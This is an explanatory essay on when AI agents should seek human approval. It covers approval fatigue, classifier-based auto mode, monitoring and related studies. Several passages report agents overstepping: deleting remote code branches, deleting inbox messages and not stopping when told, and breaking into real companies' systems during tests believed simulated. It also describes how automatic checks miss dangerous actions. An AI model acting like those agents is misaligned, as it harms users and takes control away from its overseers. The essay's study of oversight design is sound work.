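However sure an agent is, it should wait for a person's approval if a mistake would do serious harm that nobody could undo. Asking much more often than that works badly because people stop looking closely. In one experiment, 86% of paid testers approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. An automatic check caught far more of the same commands than the testers did, but still missed some.

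### Guarding against confident mistakes

An agent decides whether to ask a question partly by estimating how likely it is to be wrong. An approval prompt protects the person when that estimate is too low. If the sales agent is 99.9% sure that the writer wants it to email the finished report to a client, it will see no reason to ask her, even if she wanted to read the report first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Other agents misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking something that colleagues share for the agent's own test copy. These agents don't doubt what they are doing, so they wouldn't stop to ask.

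Asking the user when a program's confidence is low helps only a little. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a program that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete files, so that a user can block a whole category. It failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its least confident classifications to the user reduced that only to 11%, because the program had made most of its mistakes with high confidence, and raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%.

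Whether an agent needs approval should depend on the action, and the software around the model has to enforce that requirement. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Software that holds every deletion until a person approves it works even if the model ignores instructions.

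### Stakes, reversibility and powers

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three criteria for how closely software should monitor an agent, and they also suit approvals. They are stakes (how serious a failure's consequences could be), reversibility (how easily someone could correct the failure), and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions). The nonprofit counts sending messages, making payments, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible.

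The first two criteria give different answers for four actions in the sales analysis:

| Action | What a mistake could do | Can anyone undo it? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read last year's report | Little, unless the file is confidential | There is nothing to undo | Go ahead, in folders the writer has opened to the agent |
| Redraw charts in the agent's own folder | Waste some of the writer's time | Yes | Go ahead |
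| Overwrite figures in the shared spreadsheet | Put wrong figures in the finance budget | Only until someone uses them | Save a copy, then wait for approval |
| Send the report to a client | Give the client wrong or confidential figures | No | Wait for approval |

The writer asked the agent to save its totals in the shared spreadsheet, so the agent doesn't need approval to add them to an empty sheet. It does need approval to overwrite a colleague's figures, because nobody asked it to do that. Anthropic's automatic check similarly treats anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

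The agent's other powers matter because actions that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. Reading a file of staff salaries may be fine, and so may emailing a client, but an agent that can do both could send the salaries to the client. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not itself contain the information a person needs to judge it. An approval prompt that shows only the recipient's address and the subject line would not show where the attached figures came from.

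People who use agents at work apply much the same criteria. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. But 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so they didn't consider all reading safe.

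### Do people read what they approve?

In Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August they approved 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because a careful person would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic also found that people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

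The company's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have made almost no difference.

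Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might refuse more of these commands.

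In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the problem to users having to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe.

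Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't give people enough information to decide, even if they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision.

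### What hospital alarms show

Hospitals have the same problem with alarms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward, called for any action. The researchers then measured how long nurses outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm:

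| Needless alarms for that patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model. The nurses responded more slowly after more needless alarms, but that doesn't prove the alarms slowed them down. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill the patients were.

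Repetition may do more than familiarity to make people ignore requests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the reminders that 112 clinicians saw in patients' electronic records. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and less likely again when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. This suggests that agents should combine repeated requests, so that the writer approves the replacement of eight quarterly totals once instead of eight times.

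### Letting an automatic check decide

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with such a check. Actions that only read or search go ahead immediately. Edits inside the project folder do too, because people can review them later. A second model compares every other action with what the user asked for. It makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then checks again whatever it flagged.

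Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because that last rate is based on only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

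Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At these rates, out of 10,000 actions, the check would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Most of those 40 would not interrupt anyone, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. It sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. If the writer lets an agent email a draft to her colleague, that shouldn't count as permission to email a client.

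Auto mode also did better in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, though, and may choose auto mode for safer work. These percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are far higher than the rates across all use.

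The software developer Simon Willison accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

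The check saves people many interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

### Can an agent learn when to ask?

In theory, an agent could start by asking often and learn to act safely alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is possible. At each step, their agent meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of avoiding one throughout a job is the product of the chances at each step:

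P = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at the first step, and T is the number of steps. If every step is 99.9% safe, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be dangerous over a long job.

Their first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks the mentor about an ever smaller share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. There can be so many kinds of situation, each with its own right action, that the agent keeps meeting kinds it has never asked about and has to guess.

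The second result is that asking can work under three main assumptions:

1. **The mentor is almost always safe.** The proof guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor.
2. **Similar situations call for similar actions.** What the mentor did in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one.
3. **The mentor's behavior is learnable.** The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known family that standard methods can learn.

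The agent then mostly follows a policy that fits the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also when a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks shrink towards zero.

The agent in this method asks when a situation is unfamiliar rather than when its confidence is low, so asking could catch some confident mistakes. However, the guaranteed limit on the share of steps on which it asks falls slowly. If one number is enough to describe each situation, halving the limit takes about 64 times as many steps, ignoring smaller terms in the formula. With ten numbers, it takes over four trillion times as many. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need to ask much less often.

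The assumptions are also hard to meet in office work. An email to a client may differ from an email to a colleague only in its address, so software that compares situations by their text could treat the two as the same. The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands would not be safe mentors either, although showing an agent what to do may take more thought than clicking "approve". Many delegated jobs involve irreversible actions and allow only one attempt, and Plaut and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to an agent that has to do well under those conditions.

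### Every action, risky actions or monitoring?

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action. In another, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the person. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information:

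| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automatic review sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, so someone had approved every one that went ahead. Cutting the prompts almost in half didn't make people stricter. The group with their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Someone who already knows she doesn't want the agent to email clients should forbid it, because a rule to ask only postpones the decision.

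People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, where participants refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The studies used different people and actions, but Yan's participants saw few prompts, and each described the action in plain language. That suggests approval can work when prompts are rare and easy to understand. Requiring approval for every action is a poor choice for a long job. At the pace of Yan's first group, 200 prompts would take about 26 minutes, and the writer would have to stop her work for each one.

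Monitoring avoids most of these interruptions. Partnership on AI describes automated systems that track an agent as it works and halt it or call a person when something looks wrong. These systems need to be able to halt an agent because agents sometimes continue when they have good reason to stop. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that the models had been told were simulations. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack, and it almost never questioned that assumption. Auto mode's check, which wasn't running in these tests, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

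A monitor has to act before the agent takes an irreversible step, such as sending a wrong email. It can miss failures or overwhelm people with false alarms, and Partnership on AI warns that running one can cost about as much as running the agent.

The best arrangement for the writer combines approval based on risk with monitoring. The agent should be free to read the files she has chosen and edit its own files. An automatic check should cover the actions in between, and she should personally approve overwriting her colleague's figures and sending the report. She could also withhold email access from the agent and send the report herself, which would take a minute and prevent the agent from sending it early, even if the agent or the check made a mistake.

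If she does let the agent send it, the prompt should describe the effect rather than the command:

> Should I send the sales report to one client outside the company? I can't unsend it. The attached version is from 14:10 and includes sales figures for individual shops.

Her approval should apply only to that version and that client, and the software should ask again if either changes. If she refuses, she should be able to say whether she objects to this email or to sending the report at all, a distinction Salerno and colleagues also recommend. The prompt should barely interrupt her, because the report won't be ready to send until she has finished writing it.
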